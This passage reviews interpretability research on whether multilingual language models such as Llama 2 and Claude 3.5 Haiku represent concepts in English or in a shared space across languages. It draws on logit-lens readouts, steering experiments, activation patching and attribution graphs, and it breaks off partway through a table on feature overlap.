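Wendler and colleagues propose this explanation of the three phases. In the first, the model joins up words that the tokenizer has split and builds a better description of what it has read. It isn't yet working on the next word, so the readout is close to uniform. In the second, the state represents a concept, together with the context and the language wanted for the answer. It lies near the tokens that could express the concept in any language, and the English ones are nearest because the model learned mostly from English text. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that doesn't help predict that word, so token energy goes up.

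"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses a globe to illustrate how a model's internal state reaches the Chinese word for "sweet". Words sit along the equator, with English ones on the left and Chinese ones on the right. Front to back is a scale of sweetness, which stands in for concepts of every kind, and height is spare room for everything else. The state starts at the north pole, far from all words. It moves down towards the concept "sweet", where the English word is a little closer than the Chinese one, and then along the equator to the Chinese word.

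On this account, the model does not first produce the English word "flower" and then translate it. It represents the concept of a flower, and the lens shows "flower" because that is the closest word to that representation. Wendler and colleagues still accept that English is a pivot language in a semantic sense, since the concepts themselves may be biased toward English.

Low token energy is evidence for their account over a crude version of translation, in which the middle state encodes only the word "flower". It is weaker evidence against a more reasonable version. A model that translated through English would still need to keep the instruction to answer in Chinese, and probably much of the context, alongside the English word, and this extra information would also keep token energy low.

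### Exceptions and limits

The repetition task in Chinese was the only case where the target word's probability rose alongside the English word's or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. They suggest that when a language has its own token for a word, the model has less need to pass through an English-leaning state.

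Tokenization probably plays some part, but it can't explain the results by itself. The paper's appendix repeats the tests on Estonian with the smallest Llama 2, where only one of 99 words is a single token. On the repetition task, Estonian still behaved most like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers. And when Llama 2 translated into Chinese, English came first even though every Chinese answer had its own token.

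Estonian otherwise fitted the general pattern. In translation, the middle layers favoured the English word, and the Estonian word appeared only in the final layers. The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the model, which got no answers right. Mistral-7B, which is not a Llama model, gave results for Chinese that matched Llama 2's.

The study has several limits, most of which Wendler and colleagues state. It covers essentially one family of models, and the method needs the model's weights, so it can't test the closed models that most people use. The study uses toy tasks with one-word answers and looks at only the first token of each answer. Wendler and colleagues also say they understand little about how the concept space is organised. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, have since repeated the tasks on Llama-2-7B and two more multilingual models.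 They found that English was the strongest competitor in Llama 2, and that other kinds of probe disagreed with the lens.

### Whole sentences in four later models

Schut and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They studied four open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, Gemma-2-27B from Google, and Cohere's Aya-23-35B, which was designed for many languages. They used a new set of 72 everyday words, such as "animal", "cold" and "write", with ten sentence openings per word in each language. The openings allow many continuations. For example, "Il a vu un" ("He saw a") could be followed by an animal, a film or a friend.

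For example, Llama 3.1 continued "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the") with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil". In the middle layers, the lens showed "water" before "eau", "lake" before "lac" and "sun" before "soleil", but no English counterpart for "du" or "le". In a Dutch example, the English word "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("to grow"). Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that the model plans words in advance, in English.

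To measure this, Schut and colleagues had each model write 720 sentences and collected the English words that the lens produced during the writing. For each word the model had written, GPT-4o picked the closest English word from the list and graded the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). The researchers counted a word as going through English if its match got a 4 or more. In the instructions to GPT-4o, Dutch "vaas" ("vase") matched with "vessel" gets a 3 and doesn't count, but "waarop" ("on which") matched with "how" gets a 4 and does. The researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand.

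| Model | Languages it was mainly trained on | Dutch (%) | French (%) | German (%) | Mandarin (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

The table shows the share of generated words that went through English. Some of these words are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, so the lens output could be either language. Mandarin has no such words and its rates are similar to those of the other languages, so shared spelling does not explain the result.

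The more languages a model learned, the less it went through English, but with only four models, which differ in many other ways, this is only suggestive. Schut and colleagues point out that the number of languages doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama 3.1, since French and German are well represented in both. They propose model size as another factor, with smaller models relying more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and relies on English less. Llama 3.1 also went through English slightly less often for Dutch and Mandarin, which are not among its eight main languages, than for French and German. If English mainly made up for weakness in a language, one would expect the opposite.

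### Content words and grammatical words

The words that passed through English were mostly nouns and verbs. In Llama 3.1 and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. Schut and colleagues conclude that models use a space close to English to select words that carry meaning, and the language of the text to handle grammatical words.

This counts against a simple form of the translation claim. If Llama 3.1 drafted an English sentence and then translated it, the draft should contain English articles and prepositions as well as nouns. The lens results look more like a French sentence in which the model chooses each content word in something close to English.

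Part of the difference may come from the scoring, however. The noun "lac" has an obvious English equivalent, but "du" has no single-word equivalent because it combines "of" and "the". A judge will therefore find fewer English matches for words like "du", even if the model processes them just as it does nouns. Grammatical words are also easy to predict from the French words around them, so a model might need little computation in the middle layers to produce them.

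The middle layers also contained words from other languages, including some words the model never went on to write. While Llama 3.1 was completing a harmless Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends, the lens showed vulgar Dutch words. Such words were about three times as frequent for Dutch text as for English text in this model. Schut and colleagues note that Meta's safety training covered eight languages, not including Dutch.

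### Steering with English and with the reply's own language

Besides reading hidden states, Schut and colleagues changed them by *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers v to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model writes.

h ← h + γ v

The number γ sets the strength of the push. To get a vector for a topic, they took the difference between the model's states on sentences with the topic and on sentences without it. For love, v is the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". They asked which language these sentences should be in. To get a French sentence about animals, for example, they could build the vector from French or English sentences. In either case they added a second vector, made from the difference between states for French and English text, to push the model towards writing in French.

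They used five held-out words to choose the strengths, which were 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector. An attempt succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and the model's output did not break down into stuttering or nonsense. They tried several layers for each vector and reported the best ones.

The English vectors generally worked better than the others, including those made from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues show the success rates in a bar chart without numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. They report that steering worked at between 20 and 40 per cent of the layers on average, and that the choice of layer mattered least for the English vectors. Vectors for the same topic from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, so they were largely shared but each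 also had something specific to its language. The similarity rose when they added the language vector.

They argue that if the models had a concept space equally close to all languages, a French vector should steer a French sentence as well as an English vector does. English vectors steer better, which suggests that the models select these words in English.

Another possible explanation is that the English steering vectors are better estimates. The models were trained on far more English, and English words take up fewer tokens. The target words in Llama 3.1 average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German. Information about a topic is therefore spread over more positions in German, which probably makes the vector noisier. A noisier vector would steer less well even in a language-neutral space. The advantage of English is also not settled, as Schut and colleagues cite work from around the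 same time in which English vectors did about as well as vectors from the target language, or slightly better.

### Facts that two languages share

In a last set of experiments, Schut and colleagues first looked for the layers where a model stores the capital of a country, using a method called *causal tracing*. They gave the model "The capital of Canada is" and added random noise to the tokens for the country, so that it no longer produced "Ottawa". Then they restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Ottawa" returned. They did this with English, German, Dutch and French prompts. In all four models, the important states were in roughly the same layers for every language.

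They then asked whether a state splits into a fact and a language:

h(capital of Canada) = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h(hoofdstad van Canada) = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

If it does, mixing the two states in proportions α and 1 − α should leave the Ottawa part intact and blend only the languages:

α h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) h(capital of Canada) = h(Ottawa) + α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English)

They fed such mixtures into the models. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and the mixing mainly changed the language of the answer. The models could use half of a Dutch state and half of an English one to find the same city. Of the results in their paper, this one comes closest to the shared-concept claim. The test is easy in some cases. "Ottawa", for example, is spelled the same in English, Dutch, German and French, so a model can answer correctly without choosing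 a language. When the models did have to choose, they most often chose English.

Schut and colleagues compare their findings with those of Wendler and colleagues, whom they read as arguing for a universal concept space, and offer two ways to reconcile them. A model may encode a concept in a form that all languages share and still use an English-leaning form when it writes. Or the tasks may bring out different behaviour, because a prompt with one correct next token leaves the model less to decide than an open sentence with many possible continuations. Both groups find middle-layer states that are closer to English than to the other languages they tested and that contain more than English words. They differ mainly over whether the model has already chosen an English word at that point.

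## Do English readouts show that the model translates through English?

The English words in the middle layers of Llama models fit the translation claim, in which a model turns the prompt into English, works there and turns the result back. But getting from the readouts to the claim takes four premises:

1. A hidden state that decodes to an English word represents that English word.
2. The English part is what matters in that state.
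3. Later layers use the English part to produce the answer.
4. The model moves into English before this point and out of it afterwards.

If the first premise is false, the English may come from the measuring method rather than the model. If only the last premise is false, the model uses something like English to choose words but never translates the prompt.

### Does the state represent an English word?

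The logit lens applies a model's last step, the unembedding, to intermediate states it was not trained to decode. Belrose and colleagues describe two ways these states differ from final ones. The later layers may add an update whose average is far from zero, which the lens omits. The directions in which hidden states vary also drift from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end, so the unembedding can decode an earlier state incorrectly. The tuned lens corrects for both differences with its trained matrix and offset.

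The tuned lens may also erase the signal, because its training teaches it to turn a middle-layer "flower" into the final 花. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* reports that in Swallow, the Llama 2 model with extra Japanese training, adding one fixed list of numbers to the states at layer 26 was enough to turn their English readouts into Japanese ones. The list was the average difference between the states at layers 26 and 40 over thirty words. The tuned lens uses a matrix with thousands of rows and columns, so it can probably learn easily when to make this switch.

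So the plain lens might add English that the hidden states don't contain, and the tuned lens might remove English that they do. In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues applied both lenses to the same hidden states, along with a third probe that doesn't use the vocabulary. They covered up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Apertus, an open model built for many languages, and most had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team ranked the models by multilingual ability using exam questions in 44 languages. Llama-2-7B got 27.7 per cent right, Aya-23-8B 40.1, Llama-3.1-8B 48.9 and Apertus-8B 53.1.

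The third probe works with the geometry of the hidden states. For each layer and language, the researchers ran up to 100 texts through the model and fitted a bell-shaped distribution N to the resulting states, with a mean μ and a spread Σ. The probability that a new state h belongs to language l is then

q(l) = N(h; μₗ, Σₗ) ÷ sum of N(h; μₖ, Σₖ) over all candidate languages k

They compared the three probes on 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages, using states from the middle of each question. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from each state and ran a language classifier on them.

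The probes disagreed systematically:

- The plain lens gave far more probability to English than the other two did.
- The tuned lens moved the probability towards the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that it partly replaces the middle layers' language with that of the final output, as Wendler and colleagues had feared.
- The geometric probe also favoured the language of the question over English, most clearly between the halfway point and three quarters of the way through the layers.

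The gap between the plain lens and the geometric probe was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, both methods gave little probability to English in the late layers. Even there, the geometric probe sometimes gave its highest probability to a language other than English or the language of the question.

Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models, OLMo-2 and Apertus, through training, from about 210 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. At each stage they checked how often the geometric probe and a lens-based one picked the same language for a state. Agreement stayed low in both models, especially in Apertus. Adding chat training changed the results much less than switching probes did. They conclude that any claim about a latent language depends partly on the probe, and that they can't say which probe is right because nobody can observe the latent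 language directly.

A geometric probe result that favours the prompt's language is only weak evidence against the first premise, because the probe could hardly detect a pivot through English even if there were one. The probe learns what French looks like at layer 20 from the states that French text produces there. Suppose that Llama 2 turned all French into something close to English by that layer and kept a small trace of French so that it could reply in French. The probe would learn to label those near-English states French. It reports English only when a state looks more like the states from English text than those from French text.

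The plain lens is open to the opposite complaint, that it favours English words in general, but such a bias can't explain everything it returns. The bias alone would produce common English words regardless of the input, but the lens returns "flower" for "fleur" and "water" for "eau". The state must therefore carry the meaning, though possibly as a concept that lies near the English word. The first premise holds in a weak form, because the state is closer to "flower" than to 花 when measured by Llama 2's own final step.

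### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If the lens alone produced the English in the readouts, English should appear regardless of a model's training data. Several groups have applied the lens to models trained on different mixes of languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 2 and Llama 3 with Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, and BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) includes mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix.

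| Model | Training text | Language of the middle layers, according to the plain lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow-13B | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-13B | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese; mostly Japanese for Chinese and mostly English for French |
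| Baichuan-2-7B | Mainly Chinese | Chinese, even when the text is English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 2, then large Chinese collections | Chinese in most layers |
| Aya-23-8B | Balanced, exact mixture not public | English most, with several others alongside |
| Apertus-8B | Many languages | Target language early, English weak |
| BLOOM-7B | Fairly balanced | None clearly |
| mGPT-1.3B | Balanced | No sign of English |

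Baichuan-2 is the best evidence that the lens doesn't simply favour English. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese through each model and estimated the language of each layer's readout. On Chinese text, the Llama models' readouts leaned towards English in the middle layers and Chinese in the final ones. On English text, Baichuan-2's readouts leaned towards Chinese in the middle layers and English in the final ones. A lens that always favoured English would not have shown this lean towards Chinese.

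Swallow's extra training is small compared with Llama 2's original training. Japanese makes up about 92 billion of the 2.1 trillion tokens Swallow has been trained on in total, or 4 per cent. That was enough to make Japanese a second latent language, so a model's latent language doesn't just follow the overall proportions of languages in its training text. Recent training seems to have more influence than earlier training.

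The output language also matters. According to *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, LLM-jp leaned towards Japanese when writing Chinese and towards English when writing French. Trinley and colleagues measured this over 54 translation tasks in 13 languages by comparing the area under each language's probability curve across the layers. Being the target of a translation significantly changed the curve for 12 of the 13 languages, while being the source did so for only 7.

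Trinley and colleagues also found that Aya-23's curves differed significantly from Llama 3.1's in 8 of the 13 languages, although the paper lists only seven. When Aya translated English into Chinese, Japanese words gained probability in layers 20 to 27, although Japanese was neither the source nor the target. They take this as a sign that Aya draws on related languages. Some of that probability might belong to Chinese words, since the two languages share many characters and the word list removes only some of the overlaps. English was still Aya's strongest language in the middle layers, even though its training was balanced across languages.

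The result for the Chinese-adapted Llama is less informative because Chinese was the target language in the paper's example, a translation from English. A translation from French into German would better test whether the model uses Chinese as a pivot.

BLOOM and mGPT show no English in their middle layers, but that may not mean they lack a latent language. When Wu and colleagues looked at BLOOM's middle layers, the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning, and Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens works badly on BLOOM. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found no bias towards English in BLOOM-7.1B and a clear one in Qwen-3-32B, but BLOOM solved fewer than 1% of grade-school mathematics problems, so we can learn little from it about how models solve them.

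Apertus is a better example because it outperforms Llama 2 and Aya-23 in many languages. Bayazit and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B thousands of prompts to translate between non-English languages. English had a fairly high probability across Llama 2's layers, a lower one in Aya and the lowest in Apertus, where the target language's probability rose in earlier layers. Apertus may not translate through any single language.

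### How much of the state is English?

The low token energy of Llama 2's middle-layer states indicates that most of each state doesn't point towards any word, in English or any other language. The model could still translate through English if the small remaining part determines its answer. Researchers can test this by moving parts of a state into another run of the model to see which parts of the output stay the same.

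*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses 200 pairs of translation prompts to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the output language. In each pair, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word and the other asks for the Chinese translation of a French word. The researchers copied the model's hidden state at one layer from the first run into the second, then checked which of the two concepts the model named and in which language. The concept and the output language were separable, and the output language appeared in the hidden state at an earlier layer than the concept.

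*Separating Syntax from Language* adds word order. In one example, Llama-3-8B was translating "I saw the green car" into French, where the noun comes first, so the next word should be "voiture". The researchers copied in states from a run that was translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. The next word depended on which layer they copied:

| Layer copied from the Dutch run | Next word | What the Dutch run supplied |
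|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

The same order (word order, then language, then concept) appeared in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sets of sentences. In the ninth, Llama 3 switched word order and language at the same layer. The effect of word order alone was small. On noun phrases, copying a state into Llama 3 raised the probability of the word with only the new order by at most 0.09 on average, compared with 0.55 for the word with all three properties changed. In mGPT, the increase for the word with only the new order was at most 0.02.

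These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the English word matters. The state also determines the language and grammar of the next word, and the model needs both to answer. Something close to English could still determine which thing the model names. Copying a whole state can't test this narrower claim, because it copies the concept "red" whether the model stores it as an English word or in some other form.

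### Do later layers use it?

A model might hold English words in its middle layers without using them, as a leftover of English-heavy training. Wu and colleagues tried to rule this out. They propose that a model has a *semantic hub*, a region of its middle layers where inputs with the same meaning end up close together, whatever their language or form, and that this hub lies near the words of the model's dominant language. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some researchers believe that one area of the brain combines meanings from sight, sound and other sources.

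They first compared states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. In all four models, the states for matching sentences were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Then they used English words to change the hub and checked whether the output changed in other languages and formats.

For ordinary text, they took the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama 3's states while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings. For comparison, they did the same with the Spanish pair "Bueno" and "Malo" and with a Chinese pair. The English pair changed the text's sentiment about as well as the pair in the text's own language, mostly without harming fluency or relevance. Llama 2 gave similar results.

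Another test used sums such as "4=1+3". The researchers built a vector from English phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus", which only one number word can correctly complete, and used it to push models towards the next smaller number. Changing only that number would give "4=1+2", which is wrong. In more than 90 per cent of cases at the best strength, the models wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to correct the sum, giving "4=1+2+1". Using the English words "start" and "end", the researchers also got Llama 2 to change a Python command from one argument to two in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases.

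So the later layers respond to a change made with English words. But Wu and colleagues caution that the vector from "Good" to "Bad" may point in much the same direction as the vector from "Bueno" to "Malo", because models tend to arrange the words of different languages in similar patterns. Adding the English vector would then amount to adding the Spanish one. To reduce this risk in the tests on text and arithmetic, they took the vectors from middle-layer states rather than from the unembedding.

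That doesn't settle whether the direction they added is English. If the middle layers hold a shared concept of goodness, the word "Good" will produce that concept, and adding it will improve the mood of a Spanish text. If the model translates through English, English should steer better than the text's own language does. Wu and colleagues found the two about equal, which fits a shared concept better than translation through English, but Schut and colleagues found that English usually did better.

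Adding something to a state also does not show that the model was already using it. To show that the answer depends on the hidden English word, a researcher has to replace that word and see the answer change to match. Anthropic has since made such swaps inside a model as it produced a Chinese answer.

In at least one case, the later layers of Llama 2 replaced the English-leaning answer read from its middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* describes a Japanese question about the month in which the school year starts in Japan. In the middle layers, the lens showed "nine" and "September", the usual answer for American schools. The correct answer, 四 (four, for April), appeared only in the last layers. If Llama 2 had translated its middle-layer answer, it would have written the Japanese word for nine. LLM-jp showed no such error, and Swallow showed it in only one layer. This is one question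 from a small set, and the lens shows only the most probable words, so the right answer may have been present in the middle layers at lower probability.

### Disrupting the latent language

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests the related idea that models do better when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. The researchers tried to disrupt this consistency by putting distracting text before the questions. The text described the culture and history of Japan or of the English- or Chinese-speaking regions, ended with an instruction to act accordingly, and filled between 20 and 100 per cent of the model's maximum input length. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3 on translating words and answering questions about particular countries, with 2,000 fill-in-the-blank questions per task.

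To measure how steady the latent language was, they used the plain lens on the second half of the layers. For each language v, they calculated

Score(v) = sum of (Pₗ + Pₗ₊₁) · KLₗ ÷ sum of (Pₗ + Pₗ₊₁)

Here Pₗ is the probability of language v at layer l, and KLₗ is how much the readout changes between layers l and l+1. Both sums include only the layers after which some other language is in the lead. The model's score is the lowest score for any language, and a lower score means a steadier latent language. If steadiness helps, accuracy should fall as the score rises, so their correlation r should be close to −1.

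On questions about countries, LLM-jp-3 came close to this in some settings. With English questions and English distracting text, r was −0.97, but with English questions and Chinese distracting text it was −0.05. For Gemma 3, r was between +0.85 and +0.98 on English questions, the opposite of the prediction. Each correlation rests on only five points. The correlations for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 on Japanese and Chinese questions also mean very little, because the models got at most 2 per cent of those questions right, so their accuracy could hardly vary.

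The individual results are more useful than the correlations. When LLM-jp-3 answered English questions after Japanese text, its latent language was Japanese when the text filled 20 or 40 per cent of the input, and accuracy was 15 and 11 per cent respectively. Oddly, with more Japanese text the latent language became English, but accuracy hardly changed, at 10, 15 and 13 per cent. When Gemma 3 answered English questions after English text, its latent language stayed English, but accuracy fell from 29 to 12 per cent as the text got longer.

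The researchers conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to do well, though translation suffered when the distracting text was in a language the model knew less well. The experiment can't show whether the models used the English in their middle layers, because it changed the prompts and not the hidden states, and very long irrelevant text makes a question harder for other reasons. Still, the results count against the idea that a model has to pass through one particular language to reach an answer.

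### Is there a step into English and a step out?

A model that translates through English has to turn the prompt into English at some point. The logit lens can't show this step, because its readout is close to random in the first half of Llama 2's layers. It also shows what the model might output next, while a translation of the prompt would represent text the model has already read.

Tamo and colleagues looked for a translation step by comparing hidden states. They gave Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B the same exam questions in English and five other languages, averaged the hidden states over each question, and measured how similar the averages were at each layer. The similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed level in the middle and fell in the last layers. This would happen if the other languages moved towards English, but also if all the languages moved towards a common region, since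 similarity doesn't show which side has moved. BLOOM followed the same pattern even though it had shown no bias towards English in the lens.

Word order gives a sharper test. If a model translating "den roten Apfel" from German into French first made an English version, "the red apple", the first content word would be "red". According to *Separating Syntax from Language*, the middle layers of Llama 3 instead favoured "apple", because French puts the noun first ("pomme rouge"). When translating from French into German, they favoured "red". The English words followed the order of the target language. The researchers describe English as a conceptual anchor, not a syntactic one.

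So Llama 3 probably doesn't draft an English sentence and then translate it, though it could still choose words one at a time through English. But the prompts were short and followed fixed patterns, and each included a worked example from the same set, which may have primed the word order. The researchers also tested 27 sentences with more natural wording, and Aya Expanse and mGPT showed the same tendency to settle word order first.

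The evidence for a step out into the target language is much better. In most models the target language takes over in the last layers, which strongly influence the language of the output. Tamo and colleagues asked Qwen-3-32B exam questions in several languages but gave the instructions in English. It answered in the language of the question only 8 per cent of the time, though it was more accurate than when everything was in one language. Training only the last few layers, which hold 3 to 5 per cent of the model's parameters, raised the share of replies in the intended language from under 20 to over 98 per cent in six languages, with no loss of accuracy. Training the whole model gave nearly the same result.

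A late step of this kind doesn't have to be translation. The same list of numbers turned Swallow's English readouts into Japanese for every word. Translation would need a separate entry for each word, since nothing about the word "flower" predicts 花. A single shift that works for many words suggests that the model stores a word's meaning and its language separately and changes only the language. This evidence comes from thirty words in one model, and some of the shift may reflect ordinary differences between layers 26 and 40, but it fits the shared-concept claim at least as well as the translation claim.

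### What the argument establishes

When Llama 2 writes French, German, Russian or Chinese, its middle layers hold something closer to the matching English word than to the word it is about to write, and later layers respond when researchers change those states with English words. This doesn't establish that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English first, because no probe has detected this. It also doesn't show that an English word, rather than a concept that happens to lie near one, determines the answer. The claim "I translate into English and back" therefore goes beyond the evidence for Llama 2.

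The argument supports much weaker conclusions about models in general. Baichuan-2 leans on Chinese and LLM-jp largely on Japanese, while the probes don't agree on a single language for Apertus. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2025.

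## Concept features shared across languages

The probes in the Llama studies return either words or the names of languages. Even if a middle-layer state held a concept that belonged to no language, the logit lens would print a word for it, probably an English one. Testing whether a model shares concepts across languages requires a method that can describe a state without using the model's vocabulary and trace how one part of the computation leads to the next. Anthropic published such a method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

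### How researchers find features

Each layer's function fⱼ has an attention part, which copies information from earlier text positions to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one by one reveals little. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

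Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to do the work of the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. These units are the features. Each one belongs to a layer and reads the hidden state there:

a(j) = JumpReLU( Eⱼ h(j) )

Here h(j) is the hidden state that goes into the MLP of layer j, and a(j) lists how active each of that layer's features is. Each row of the matrix Eⱼ is the direction that one feature looks for. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

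ŷ(j) = D(1→j) a(1) + D(2→j) a(2) + … + D(j→j) a(j)

The matrix D(k→j) specifies what each feature in layer k adds at layer j. A feature in layer 5 can contribute directly to layer 12, which keeps the diagrams short. Training penalises the squared difference between ŷ(j) and the MLP's true output. It also penalises feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at any position, out of up to 30 million in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

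Researchers don't specify in advance which features the transcoder should find. After training, they label each feature based on the passages where it is active. If a feature is active on "small", "petit" and 小, they will label it as smallness, without reference to a particular language.

### From features to a graph

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which imitates the original imperfectly. For a small 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the transcoder misses as error terms and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The replacement model then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, though nobody can interpret the error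 terms.

With attention fixed, features affect one another in a simple additive way. The direct effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If s has activity 5 and the connection has strength 0.4, s adds 2 to the input of t, and the total input of t is the sum of all such effects. An *attribution graph* draws these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step keeps those that matter most for the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then sort related features into groups by hand.

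The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating groups of features inside Claude. For example, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some effects on other features are guaranteed to agree with the graph because the method holds everything before a chosen layer at fixed values, so the change in Claude's answer is better evidence.

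### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer, for example "large", "grand" or 大.

The graphs for the three prompts had similar structures. Features for small size became active on the word for "small", and features for antonyms became active in the middle layers at the last position. The small-size and antonym features together led to features that favour saying "large". Separate features tracked the language. For example, some were active after an opening quotation mark in French, and others at the beginning of a French document. These language features led to features that favour the word for "large"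 in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the computation as an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. If these are separate parts, replacing one should leave the other two unchanged.

| Part they replaced | Where in the model | What they put in its place | Answer in all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last position | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
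| Operand | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last position | Language features from a prompt in another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in the French and Chinese ones. If Claude had a separate French system for finding opposites, features from an English prompt should have had no useful effect on it. The same-language claim therefore fails for this task.

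The swaps alone are weaker evidence against the translation claim, because English features would also work in a model that first translated French into English. But such a model should have English-specific features in the middle of its French graph. Lindsey and colleagues instead describe middle features that are active on text in many languages, and language-specific features that are mainly near the beginning and the end.

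Two details complicate the result in the table. To replace antonyms with synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues made the synonym features six times as active as they are in an ordinary synonym prompt. The change took hold at about four times the ordinary level in each language, which supports a shared mechanism, but the model never reaches such values by itself. Also, they had grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so most of these features are present in each language, but their importance varies.

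### How far languages overlap on ordinary text

One question about opposites could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured overlap on paragraphs about many topics. Claude translated each paragraph into French and Chinese. For each layer, the researchers listed the features that were active anywhere in a paragraph and compared two versions of it:

overlap = number of features active in both ÷ number active in at least one

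If an English paragraph and its French translation each activated 1,000 features and shared 500, the overlap would be 500 out of 1,500 distinct features, or a third. Unrelated paragraphs also share some features, such as those for commas or formal writing, so the researchers used the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that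 shared representations are linked to a model's capabilities, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the same kind of overlap in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in its version with 27 billion parameters. Karne compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases of them, so that the two texts differed in language, alphabet and wording and shared only their meaning. The average overlap across all layers was 0.39, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. For unrelated sentences it was 0.13. Karne also changed one property at a time:

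| What differed between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
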